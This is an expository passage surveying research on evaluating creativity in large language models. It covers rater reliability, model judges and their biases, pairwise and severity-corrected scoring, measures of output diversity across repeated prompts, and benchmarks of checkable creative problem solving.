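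Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, used this technique on 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Three trained raters marked each idea from 1 to 7. The reliability of a single rater was 0.45, which means that 45% of the variation in one rater's marks reflected differences between ideas that the raters agreed on. Averaging cancels some of the disagreement. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

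R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.45 and k = 3, R is 1.35/1.90, or 0.71. This limits how well any automatic scorer can appear to perform. A scorer that exactly predicted the average rating from an unlimited panel of such raters would still correlate with these three raters' average at only √0.71, or about 0.84.

Lay readers agree with one another much less than experts do. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects published agreement figures, including 0.42 for readers trained in creative writing and 0.08 for lay readers. If we treat those figures as the reliability of a single reader, matching the 0.71 of Lyu and colleagues' panel would take three or four trained readers or about 28 lay readers. The paper also includes a figure of 0.83 for ten poets rating poems, but this is for the poets in aggregate and, by the formula, would correspond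 to only about 0.33 for a single poet.

Adding raters helps only if their disagreement is noise. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which researchers differed considerably over the novelty of machine-generated research ideas. It concludes that disagreement is a structural part of judging creative work. If two experts value different things, their average rating may be stable and still describe neither expert's opinion. An automatic judge that reproduces the average would then poorly predict what either expert would choose.

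### The Torrance tests applied to stories

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to make expert judgement more systematic. Eight creative writing experts helped turn the four Torrance dimensions (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) into 14 yes-or-no tests of a finished short story. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, 12 by professional writers and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts assessed each story and gave reasons for every answer.

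The experts' agreement on individual tests was 0.41 after correction for chance. The correlation between their total scores, counted as the number of tests a story passed, was 0.69. So experts who disagree about whether a particular story is original may still largely agree on which stories are better overall.

The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, against 30% for Claude's and 9% for ChatGPT's. Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked three language models to apply the tests, and the models' verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. Those models are more than three years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the researchers checked how well the experts agreed with each other before using the experts' verdicts to assess the models.

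### A model judge that gave every model full marks

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They took 100 stories people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and generated 100 more with five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 readers, mostly not experts, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them. The open model Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories on the same scales, one quality at a time.

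The table shows the average ratings for three of the qualities. The last column compares the judge's ranking of the human-written stories with the readers' ranking.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |
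| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |

The readers saw no significant difference in creativity between the two groups of stories. The true difference could plausibly range from 0.14 in favour of people to 0.36 in favour of the models, based on the published standard errors. However, the readers found the models' stories more elaborate and more authentic.

The judge gave every model-written story the maximum score for creativity and five other qualities. A benchmark based on these scores would show all five models tied, so its results could not correlate with MMLU-Pro or anything else.

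The judge's marks for the human stories varied, but they correlated only weakly with the readers' marks. The table reports the correlation as Kendall's τ, which is the share of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.23 means that the judge and the readers put about 61% of pairs in the same order. For surprise, the share was about half, as expected by chance.

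Some of that disagreement probably comes from the readers. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and Tutone and colleagues do not report how well the readers agreed. If they agreed as little as the lay readers in Spangher and colleagues' collection, their average rating would have a reliability of about 0.16 by the formula, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.40. If they agreed as well as Lyu and colleagues' trained raters, that correlation would be about 0.80. The low correlations therefore show that this judge could not replace these readers, but they do not show how much of the disagreement came from the judge.

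Language may also have narrowed the gap between human and model stories. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was reading the model's wording.

These results are very different from those of Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose experts saw a very large gap. But the later study used much better models, amateur writers instead of professionals, and readers who were mostly not experts. Any of these changes could have closed the gap, and we can't tell from the two studies which one did.

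Tutone and colleagues also tried measures that need no judge. One of them, the Creativity Index, checks how much of a text already exists on the web. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it finds the share of the text's words that don't belong to any passage of at least that length that also appears in a huge collection of web pages, then adds up the shares. The index correlated with the readers' creativity ratings at 0.07. This isn't very surprising, because the index, like the Divergent Association Task, measures novelty without appropriateness, so a page of random words would get a nearly perfect score.

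### The standards that model judges use

Lyu and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. Earlier research had identified 26 criteria that people use to judge whether a product is creative, including rarity, ease of use, artistry and brand name. The researchers asked six models how important each criterion was, and counted 17 of the 26 as part of the models' shared standard. The models gave most weight to novelty and least to context, such as whether a product is fashionable or comes from a well-known brand.

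Only 11 of those 17 standards meet the paper's own rule, which requires the whole 95% interval around the models' average rating to lie above the midpoint of the scale. For the other six, including surprise and functionality, the models differed so much that the interval includes the midpoint.

The six models then rated the 1,103 ideas that the trained raters had marked. The models' average rating correlated with the raters' average at 0.50. Noise in the raters' marks would limit even a perfect scorer to about 0.84, so without that noise the correlation would be nearer 0.59. GPT-4.1 mini did best, at 0.52, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.41.

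Models that reported using more standards agreed better with people. But the comparison included only six models, most of them small, inexpensive versions, and better models might list more standards and also judge ideas better without one causing the other. A model's stated standards may also differ from the ones that affect its ratings.

Lyu and colleagues tested one standard more directly, with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some of the 1,195 participants read only a description of a product, while others also read a sentence about its context, such as its brand. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average, and by 0.33 when it was about fashion, but changed the models' ratings by only 0.01.

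Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. A company choosing which product to sell might want a judge that considers fashion, while a research funder probably wouldn't want an applicant's reputation to make the idea seem more creative. In this case, a judge that agreed more closely with people would also have copied their bias.

A longer list of criteria may not be enough to bring model judges' ratings closer to people's. Spangher and colleagues tested how well models can convey each of about 1,200 concepts to one another. One model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and wrote an instruction to explain the labels. The researchers then checked whether that instruction produced the same labels on new texts.

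Models conveyed concepts based on local patterns, like the surprise ending, well, but not others, such as "comic voice". Examples barely helped. The trend across models suggested that larger models would not fix this, although that is an extrapolation and could be wrong. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models seemed unable to convey. Some qualities that readers recognise may therefore be hard to write into a model judge's instructions.

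### Comparing two works at a time

If a judge gives nearly everything 5 out of 5, one remedy is to ask which of two works is better. A judge can no longer praise both equally, unless the rules allow a tie. Researchers usually convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If two models have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)))

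In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work for the company Springboards.ai, recruited 678 advertising and marketing practitioners through professional bodies. The practitioners compared 11,012 pairs of responses from 16 models, which had written customer insights and campaign ideas for 100 brands. The top model, DeepSeek Chat, scored 0.18 and the bottom one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored −0.27. This difference of 0.45 means practitioners would prefer DeepSeek Chat's response to GPT-3.5 Turbo's only about 61% of the time.

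This is a small gap, considering that GPT-3.5 Turbo was far behind the others on knowledge tests. Short marketing ideas may not need much of what a stronger model adds. The practitioners' tastes may also differ so much that their votes largely cancel out. Practitioners in the United States, for instance, favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among the British and Australians.

Bhat and colleagues then had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. The three judges, three sets of instructions and three kinds of task gave 27 correlations between the judges' and practitioners' rankings of the 16 models, ranging from 0.04 to 0.63. Only five were statistically significant, which requires a correlation of about 0.50 with 16 models.

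Bhat and colleagues sensibly conclude that model judges should not rank models for this kind of work, but the correlations probably make the judges look worse than they are. Each kind of task had about a third of the votes, or roughly 460 comparisons per model, so each model's score has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between the best and worst models was usually under 0.3. The practitioners' own ranking would probably change noticeably if they voted again, so even a very good judge could not match it closely.

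Some of the disagreement was systematic, though. The judges often placed o3 near the top, while the practitioners as a whole placed it near the middle.

Bhat and colleagues also gave the models Torrance-style tasks and had GPT-4o mark the answers. GPT-4o's originality marks correlated with the practitioners' ranking at 0.33 on a task about new uses for objects and at 0.20 on short fiction. These weak correlations could come from the tasks or from the marking, since GPT-4o had been an unreliable judge of the marketing ideas.

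Pairwise judging has worked better on narrower questions. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026), a model judged which of two solutions to a practical puzzle was more novel. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the majority view of human annotators, but the check covered only 30 solutions.

Tan and colleagues used a panel of three model agents to judge appropriateness, the other half of creativity. One agent analysed the problem, one the solution and one the criterion, such as safety or feasibility. They then shared their analyses and reached a yes-or-no verdict. The panel was about as accurate as an individual human annotator on practical puzzles and on story writing. It seems easier for a model to judge whether a solution is safe or a plot is coherent than to judge how creative it is.

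### Judges trained on readers' choices

Another fix is to train a judge on readers' choices. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. They built a test set of 2,480 pairs and a training set of 43,827.

Upvotes are a crude signal, and Fein and colleagues put much of their work into cleaning them. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The preferred story was still the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed more pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred. A small judge model trained without pairing stories by time reached only 65% accuracy. One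 trained with that pairing but without the length correction reached 70%, but it strongly preferred longer stories.

Guessing would score 50% on the final test. Small open models without special training scored between 56% and 60%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge, scored 73%. The best trained judges reached 78%, although they had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first lowered accuracy to 72%, whereas in mathematics written steps usually help.

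Researchers still use LitBench to test new judges. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to train judges on human critiques and tests the judges on LitBench, averaging accuracy over both orders of each pair.

A judge trained this way learns the preferences of one forum's users. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. Those are merits in a short post, but a literary magazine's editors might choose differently. If a developer trained a writing model to score well with this judge, the model would presumably use these devices often.

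Fein and colleagues also checked their judge on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and worst of 64 stories, and 46 crowd workers said which of the two they preferred. The workers generally agreed with the judge. This is encouraging, but telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

### Correcting for severe and lenient judges

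Judges also differ in how generous they are, so when different judges mark different works, a work can score well just because it went to a lenient judge. Judge response theory deals with this by adapting item response theory, with works in place of test-takers and judges in place of questions. In the two-parameter formula, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))), P is now the probability that a judge gives a work more than a certain mark, θ is the quality of the work, β is the judge's threshold for going above that mark (higher for severe judges), and α is how closely the judge's marks follow quality.

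Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) used the method on three model judges in *AGC-Bench*, a large collection of creativity benchmarks. Each of 92,080 responses received ratings from two of the three judges. GPT-4.1 mini was the most lenient, with an estimated severity of −0.90, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most severe, at 0.04.

An example with two judges of those severities shows what the correction does. Each number is the judge's threshold for giving a high mark, and α is 1 for both. Story X, with a quality of −0.5, goes only to the lenient judge, and story Y, with a quality of 0.3, goes only to the severe one. The chance of a high mark is 1/(1 + e^(−0.40)), or 60%, for X and 1/(1 + e^(−0.26)), or 56%, for Y, so the worse story is more likely to get one.

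The method estimates each judge's severity from stories that both judges have marked. On stories with a quality of 0, the lenient judge gives a high mark 71% of the time and the severe judge 49%. Since the stories are the same, the difference must come from the judges. The method then treats a high mark from the severe judge as stronger evidence of quality, which tends to rank Y above X.

The ranking of 83 models after correction correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a single uncorrected judge, so the correction changed little. The method also can't remove a preference that all the judges share. If both judges in the example gave extra credit for polished prose, the gap between them would stay the same, and the method would count the polish as quality.

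Beaty and colleagues then trained an open model, AGC-Judge, to reproduce the corrected ratings at a much lower cost than running several commercial judges. Its ratings correlated with the corrected ratings at 0.94 on responses kept out of training, and at 0.83 on three benchmarks outside its training data. All 48,299 ratings in the training data were derived from models' marks of models' responses, with no human ratings. Both correlations measure agreement with other model judges, so they could be high even if those judges rated creativity poorly.

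A separate test compared AGC-Judge with people on 718 very short stories written by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Human raters and an earlier GPT judge had already rated the stories for creativity. AGC-Judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.65 and with the GPT judge's at 0.80. The GPT judge's ratings had correlated with the human ratings at 0.66, so AGC-Judge was no closer to the human ratings than the older judge.

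AGC-Judge was less biased towards models than the GPT judge, however. The human raters gave GPT-4's stories almost the same average as the human-written ones, 2.94 against 2.93. The GPT judge rated GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher than the human-written ones, and AGC-Judge rated them 0.51 points higher.

Beaty and colleagues tested whether AGC-Judge was responding to style. They had another model rewrite 50 responses to several creative tasks, making people's answers more polished and models' answers more casual while keeping the ideas the same. The average score changed by about half a point or less for either kind of rewrite, on a scale from 10 to 50. AGC-Judge may therefore give higher scores to the kinds of ideas that models produce rather than to their polish, although 50 responses are too few to rule out an effect of style.

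## Experiments that put the same prompt to a model many times

Judges and exam-scoring programs usually mark each answer separately, and an average of such marks cannot show whether a model repeats itself. Suppose two models are each asked ten times to suggest a way for a village library to raise money. The first suggests a second-hand book sale every time, in ten different wordings. The second suggests a book sale, a quiz night, a sponsored read and seven other ideas. If a judge gives every suggestion 8 out of 10, both models average 8. They would still tie after a hundred requests, because no mark depends on any other answer.

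Repeating an answer does no harm on MMLU, where each question has one right answer. But a librarian who wanted a list of ideas would get almost nothing new after the first reply from a model that repeats itself. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that over 90% evaluated only a single answer or the best of several.

### Three measures of variety

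The simplest measure is average embedding distance, which works like the score on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) but compares whole answers instead of single words. It takes little compute, but it reflects differences in wording and style as well as in ideas.

Zhang and colleagues instead count functionally distinct answers. Two answers are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot but new character names does not count as distinct. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers and trained a small classifier on them. On 100 further pairs, its labels matched people's 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 71% according to the appendix. They use the classifier to compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches. The first library model would score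 1 out of 10, and the second 10 out of 10.

A second score from Zhang and colleagues adds quality. After each answer, an imaginary user asks for another with probability p, and an answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × the sum of pⁱ⁻¹uᵢ over the new answers

Here k is the number of answers, i is an answer's place in the sequence, and uᵢ is its quality from 1 to 10. With p = 0.8, only the first book sale counts for the first library model, so it scores 0.224 × 8, or 1.8, while the second model scores 8.

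The third measure, semantic entropy, came from research on detecting when models invent facts. Tan and colleagues adapted it to creativity by drawing ten answers from a model, sorting them into classes by meaning, and calculating

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of the probability that falls in class C. If every answer is equally probable, the first library model scores 0 and the second scores log 10, or 2.30. A model that suggested a book sale six times, a quiz three times and a raffle once would score 0.90. Raising e to that power gives about 2.5, so its answers are about as varied as if they were spread evenly over two and a half ideas.

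Tan and colleagues checked the measures against three annotators' judgments of which models' ideas were broader on 50 practical puzzles. Chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for embedding similarity, and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on repeated words. High entropy is not good in itself, though, because on a question with one right answer it suggests that the model is guessing.

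### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench has 100 prompts written for the benchmark, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Zhang and colleagues gave each prompt to 20 models, ten times per model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
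| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models tended to give more varied answers than larger ones in the same family, which fits the negative correlation that Schapiro and colleagues found between MMLU-Pro scores and output diversity. However, the most varied model, Llama 3.2 1B, had low utility because many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the 20 models tested.

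That ranking depends on p. At p = 0.8, the imaginary user reads between four and five of the ten answers on average, which is a lot for someone who wants a dinner recipe. For a user who reads only one answer, the larger models did better. All 20 models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether a user who gets repetitive answers from one model would get different ones from another. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations, chose 100, and had more than 70 models each answer every request 50 times. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.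 Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

The meaning of these figures depends on how similar two answers to the same prompt would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, but most of those pairs are answers to different prompts. The current version of their paper describes this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

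In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the original answers, using pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is about two to three times the stricter baseline, a much smaller difference than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

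Counting how often each idea appears gives a clearer picture than cosine similarity. Jiang and colleagues had asked models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of those answers and found that 90.2% described time as a river, while only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% described time as a river.

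Time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody has established how many people would do so today if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but did not use the submissions as a baseline because they suspected that most came from language models.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that sixteen models responding to the same short case produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct formulations, only slightly more than the 1.43 from sixteen responses by one model. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the order of a list in the prompt varied only in the single-model runs.

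### Designs that meet the brief

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on web page design. It used 80 tasks, each with two briefs that had the same goal but differed in content and kind of product. Fifteen models produced one page for each of the 160 briefs, and human designers worked from the same briefs. A program compared the layout and colours of two pages and scored how different they were on a scale from 0 to 1.

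| Measure | Models | Human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Originality: difference from other models' pages for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Creative range: difference between the pages for a task's two versions | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness: share of the brief's requirements met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |

The best models score slightly higher than the human designers on appropriateness, but the other two rows show a large gap that appropriateness doesn't measure. One model's designs for two unrelated tasks differed by 0.811 on average, so the models could vary their pages more than they did when only the product and content changed.

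GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality of any model (0.646) but the lowest creative range (0.472). It has a distinctive style but applies it to nearly everything. It still ranked first overall among the models, partly because creative range makes up only a tenth of the ranking's diversity component.

The comparison favors the human designers. Several took part, and they adapted published designs from online libraries, so two versions of a task could easily start from different sources. The models worked at their default settings without being asked for variety. The originality row also compares people with models, so it doesn't show how much the designers differed from one another. Rusia and colleagues work for Kombai, which develops AI products for interface design.

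### Three years of models

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (August 2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues examined whether models' answers have become more similar over time, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model suggested unusual uses for ten objects and answered the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, once each. The researchers then measured the embedding distance between the answers of models from different developers released at about the same time.

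The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 requests. The direction was the same in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which used different models to represent each family.

Those repetitions varied the models but kept the same prompts, which covered only ten objects. Patel and colleagues also embedded each list of uses as a single text, so if newer models write lists of a similar length and layout, the distance could fall even if the ideas are as different as before. The decline on ordinary requests is so far too small to matter much to a user, but there is no sign that newer models have become more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported.

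### Variety that is worth having

Random text would score high on embedding distance, much as random nouns did on the DAT. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only answers that are good enough to use. One of its tests has 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which describes an input and leaves open what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors, and two programs are different if they give different outputs for the same inputs. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

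If a base model writes ten programs and three run, all of them different, it scores 0.3. If a tuned model writes ten and nine run, with five different programs among them, it scores 0.5, although its working programs are more repetitive. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models tuned on human preferences produced more useful variety than base models because many more of their programs worked. Whether tuning reduces variety therefore depends on whether broken answers count. Instruction tuning can still reduce variety where nearly every answer is acceptable. On the DAT, for example, it reduced the number of distinct words that models used.

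Many users want only one good answer, but they may not all want the same one. Jiang and colleagues had each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests compared by 25 people, who often disagreed about which was better. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers they published, while eight human writers named eight different cars. Variety is not always useful, however. A patient asking about a drug dose should get the same answer every time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much variety people want.

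### Asking for something different

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to recover the missing variety in three models. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be novel helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer, with all the earlier ones still in the conversation, made the models' answers about as varied as those of the eight human writers, so the models could evidently produce other good answers.

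Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with rewording the prompt, at least by embedding measures. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of spread more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Some of the gain was probably in wording and style.

A popular technique called verbalized sampling has the model list several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than asking for all the answers at once. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that restoring some of a model's layers to their state before instruction tuning increased variety, even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling.

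These results suggest that low variety is more a default behaviour than a limit on what models can do. But the most successful method works within one conversation, and when a thousand people each ask for a story idea separately, the model has no access to the ideas it gave the others.

### One model and many people

The eight writers in NoveltyBench were eight different people. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person, asked ten times for the best car, would probably repeat the same answer too. Neither they nor Rusia and colleagues measured how often one person repeats an answer, so their results don't show that a model is less inventive than an individual.

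These experiments show that rerunning a model is a poor substitute for asking more people. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered survey questions repeatedly as the same described person. Real people's answers varied in ways the descriptions didn't explain, and the model's answers had only 12% of that variation. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in psychology experiments, reports similarly narrow answers from repeated runs. When researchers asked the model to predict the spread of human answers, its prediction was usually closer to the real spread than the spread of its own repeated answers was. A model can therefore predict that people will differ and still answer in much the same way each time.

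The right comparison depends on how the model is used. To judge whether a model is a good brainstorming partner, a tester should compare its list of ideas with one person's list. If millions of people take their ideas from the same model, it is fair, though demanding, to compare its ideas with those of a population.

### Quality on unusual prompts

The measures of variety compare a model's answers only with one another or with other models' answers, so they would not detect ten different answers that are all clichés. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, compare prompts and answers with existing text. Their novelty score is the share of four-word sequences that do not appear in the Pile, a large text collection from 2020. They propose judging creativity by the quality of a model's answers in the long tail, the prompts where this score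 is highest.

Researchers examined 26 open models on 15 benchmarks, including a set of creative writing prompts that they divided into five groups by novelty. Within each group, they ranked the models by a reward model's scores and compared that ranking with Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking. Agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.39 and 0.33 in the two groups with the most novel prompts and between 0.06 and 0.15 in the other three. With at most 26 models, each figure has a standard error of about 0.14 or more, so no single difference between groups is convincing. However, the trend toward higher agreement on more novel prompts was statistically significant when they used ten groups.

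The same pattern appeared on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where agreement was 0.40 and 0.22 in the two most novel groups and 0.10 to 0.18 in the rest. This is odd for a measure of creativity. Unusual questions may just distinguish strong models from weak ones better, and Wang, Huang and colleagues accept that they cannot separate their measure from general capability. Novelty does differ from difficulty, though, since the most novel and the hardest questions overlapped by only 7% on one set of mathematics problems.

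The measure is useful for testing methods meant to make models more creative. Of ten such methods, only one improved quality on the most novel prompts, and it made the answers less novel overall. Doubling the temperature raised novelty by 36.5% but lowered quality on those prompts by 55.3%. The tests used small open models, so larger ones might do better.

### Proposals that combine variety with a check

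*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, criticises benchmarks because they "consider datapoints in isolation" and proposes many alternatives. In one, a version of the telephone game, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, and repeats the process with the new summary. The score is the number of rounds before a story repeats. In another, the model sees a list of ideas and has to produce one as different from them as possible. Without a separate check on quality, a model could score well on both tests by writing nonsense.

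Gwern's proposal for Fermi problems includes such a check. These problems ask for a rough estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. A solver could start from the number of households with pianos, or from the number of schools, churches and concert halls. The tester would collect many answers, discard any that are wrong by a factor of more than 100, and score the variety of the rest, so repeating the same calculation would add almost nothing to the score.

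## Problem-solving tasks whose solutions can be checked

Some tasks set a goal but leave the solver to find the method. If testers can reliably check whether the solver has reached the goal, they do not need people to make subjective judgments about the solution. Researchers have built such tests from household objects, quiz questions, programs, letter strings and small video games.

### Using objects for a new purpose

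Functional fixedness is the habit of seeing an object only in its usual role. In *MacGyver* (2024), Tian and colleagues gave people and models more than 1,600 everyday problems meant to trigger it. In one, the solver has to get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken foam noodle, leaking goggles and long tongs. The solver could clamp the skimmer's handle in the tongs for extra reach, or swim down with the skimmer. People struggled when a problem needed specialist knowledge, while the models of the time proposed physically impossible steps. Someone has to decide whether each plan would work, and testers have often used a model to do this.

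EscapeBench (2024) puts the model in a text version of an escape room, where the game determines whether an action works. Without hints, models from 2024 got only about 15% of the way through on average.

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) used an answer key instead of a judge. They had GPT-5.2 describe the parts of 3,816 household objects, the properties of each part and what those properties make possible. They generated about 14,000 tasks from this database, working backwards from the solution.

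In their example, a key opens a sealed box. The generator starts with a use from the database, here cutting tape with the tip of a door key, which works because the tip is hard and narrow and the tape is softer. It then writes a scene in which that use would help, such as a taped parcel in a hallway with no scissors. Finally, it adds other objects, such as a sponge, a cushion and a wooden spoon, and leaves out any that would do the job better than the key.

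The model under test receives the scene and a description of every part of every object. It has to infer that the tape on the parcel needs to be slit, then find something hard and narrow to do it with. The sponge and the cushion are too soft, and the spoon's handle is hard but blunt, so the right choice is the key's tip. "Key, tip, drag it along the seam" matches the reference answer. "Key, head" names the right object but the wrong part. "Spoon, end of the handle, punch through the tape between the flaps" scores nothing, although it would open many parcels.

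| Solver | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Ten people, on 100 tasks | 45.0% | 14.6% |

With the usual numbers of objects and parts, random choice would find the right object about 14% of the time and the right part about 2%. All the solvers did much better than chance, but the people did worst. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the burden of reading so many descriptions, which is plausible. The people's result also means that this is not a test that is easy for people but hard for models.

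A model with 4 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, which would be surprising on an exam-style test. Qian and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning does not reliably lead to creative tool use. Another possible explanation is that many of GPT-5.2's "wrong" answers may have been workable ideas that were not in the answer key. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object altogether, a model judge still gave its plans 4.30 out of 5 for feasibility, compared with 4.39 when it chose the right object and part. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2.69 and 3.23.

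However, the same judge preferred the keyed solution to the model's in more than 95% of comparisons, and attributed most failures across all models to physical impossibility. But the judge was given a written justification of the keyed solution before comparing, and the people who reviewed the keyed solutions found them only moderately persuasive, at 3.58 out of 5.

Changing the task format produced a result that depends less on the answer key. When models had to ask for object descriptions one at a time, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on a sample of the tasks, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Both models looked at fewer than three objects on average, so they settled on a solution before seeing most of what was in the room.

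### Quiz questions that need a leap

Since the 1970s, teams of six on the Russian television game *What? Where? When?* have had 60 seconds to answer questions that viewers send in. *CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,061 of these questions in Russian and English. The model receives only the question and has to write a short answer, which GPT-4o compares with the official one.

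One question is to name the two elements missing from a gift that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris, which French craftsmen had made from African materials. Perhaps someone removed them to spare the envoy of a young republic embarrassment. A solver might infer ebony and ivory from the African materials, a chess set from the black and white, and the two kings from the embarrassment they could cause a republic's envoy. Gemini 3 Flash had the relevant facts and came up with ebony and ivory, but it did not connect them to the missing kings and answered "chains and shackles".

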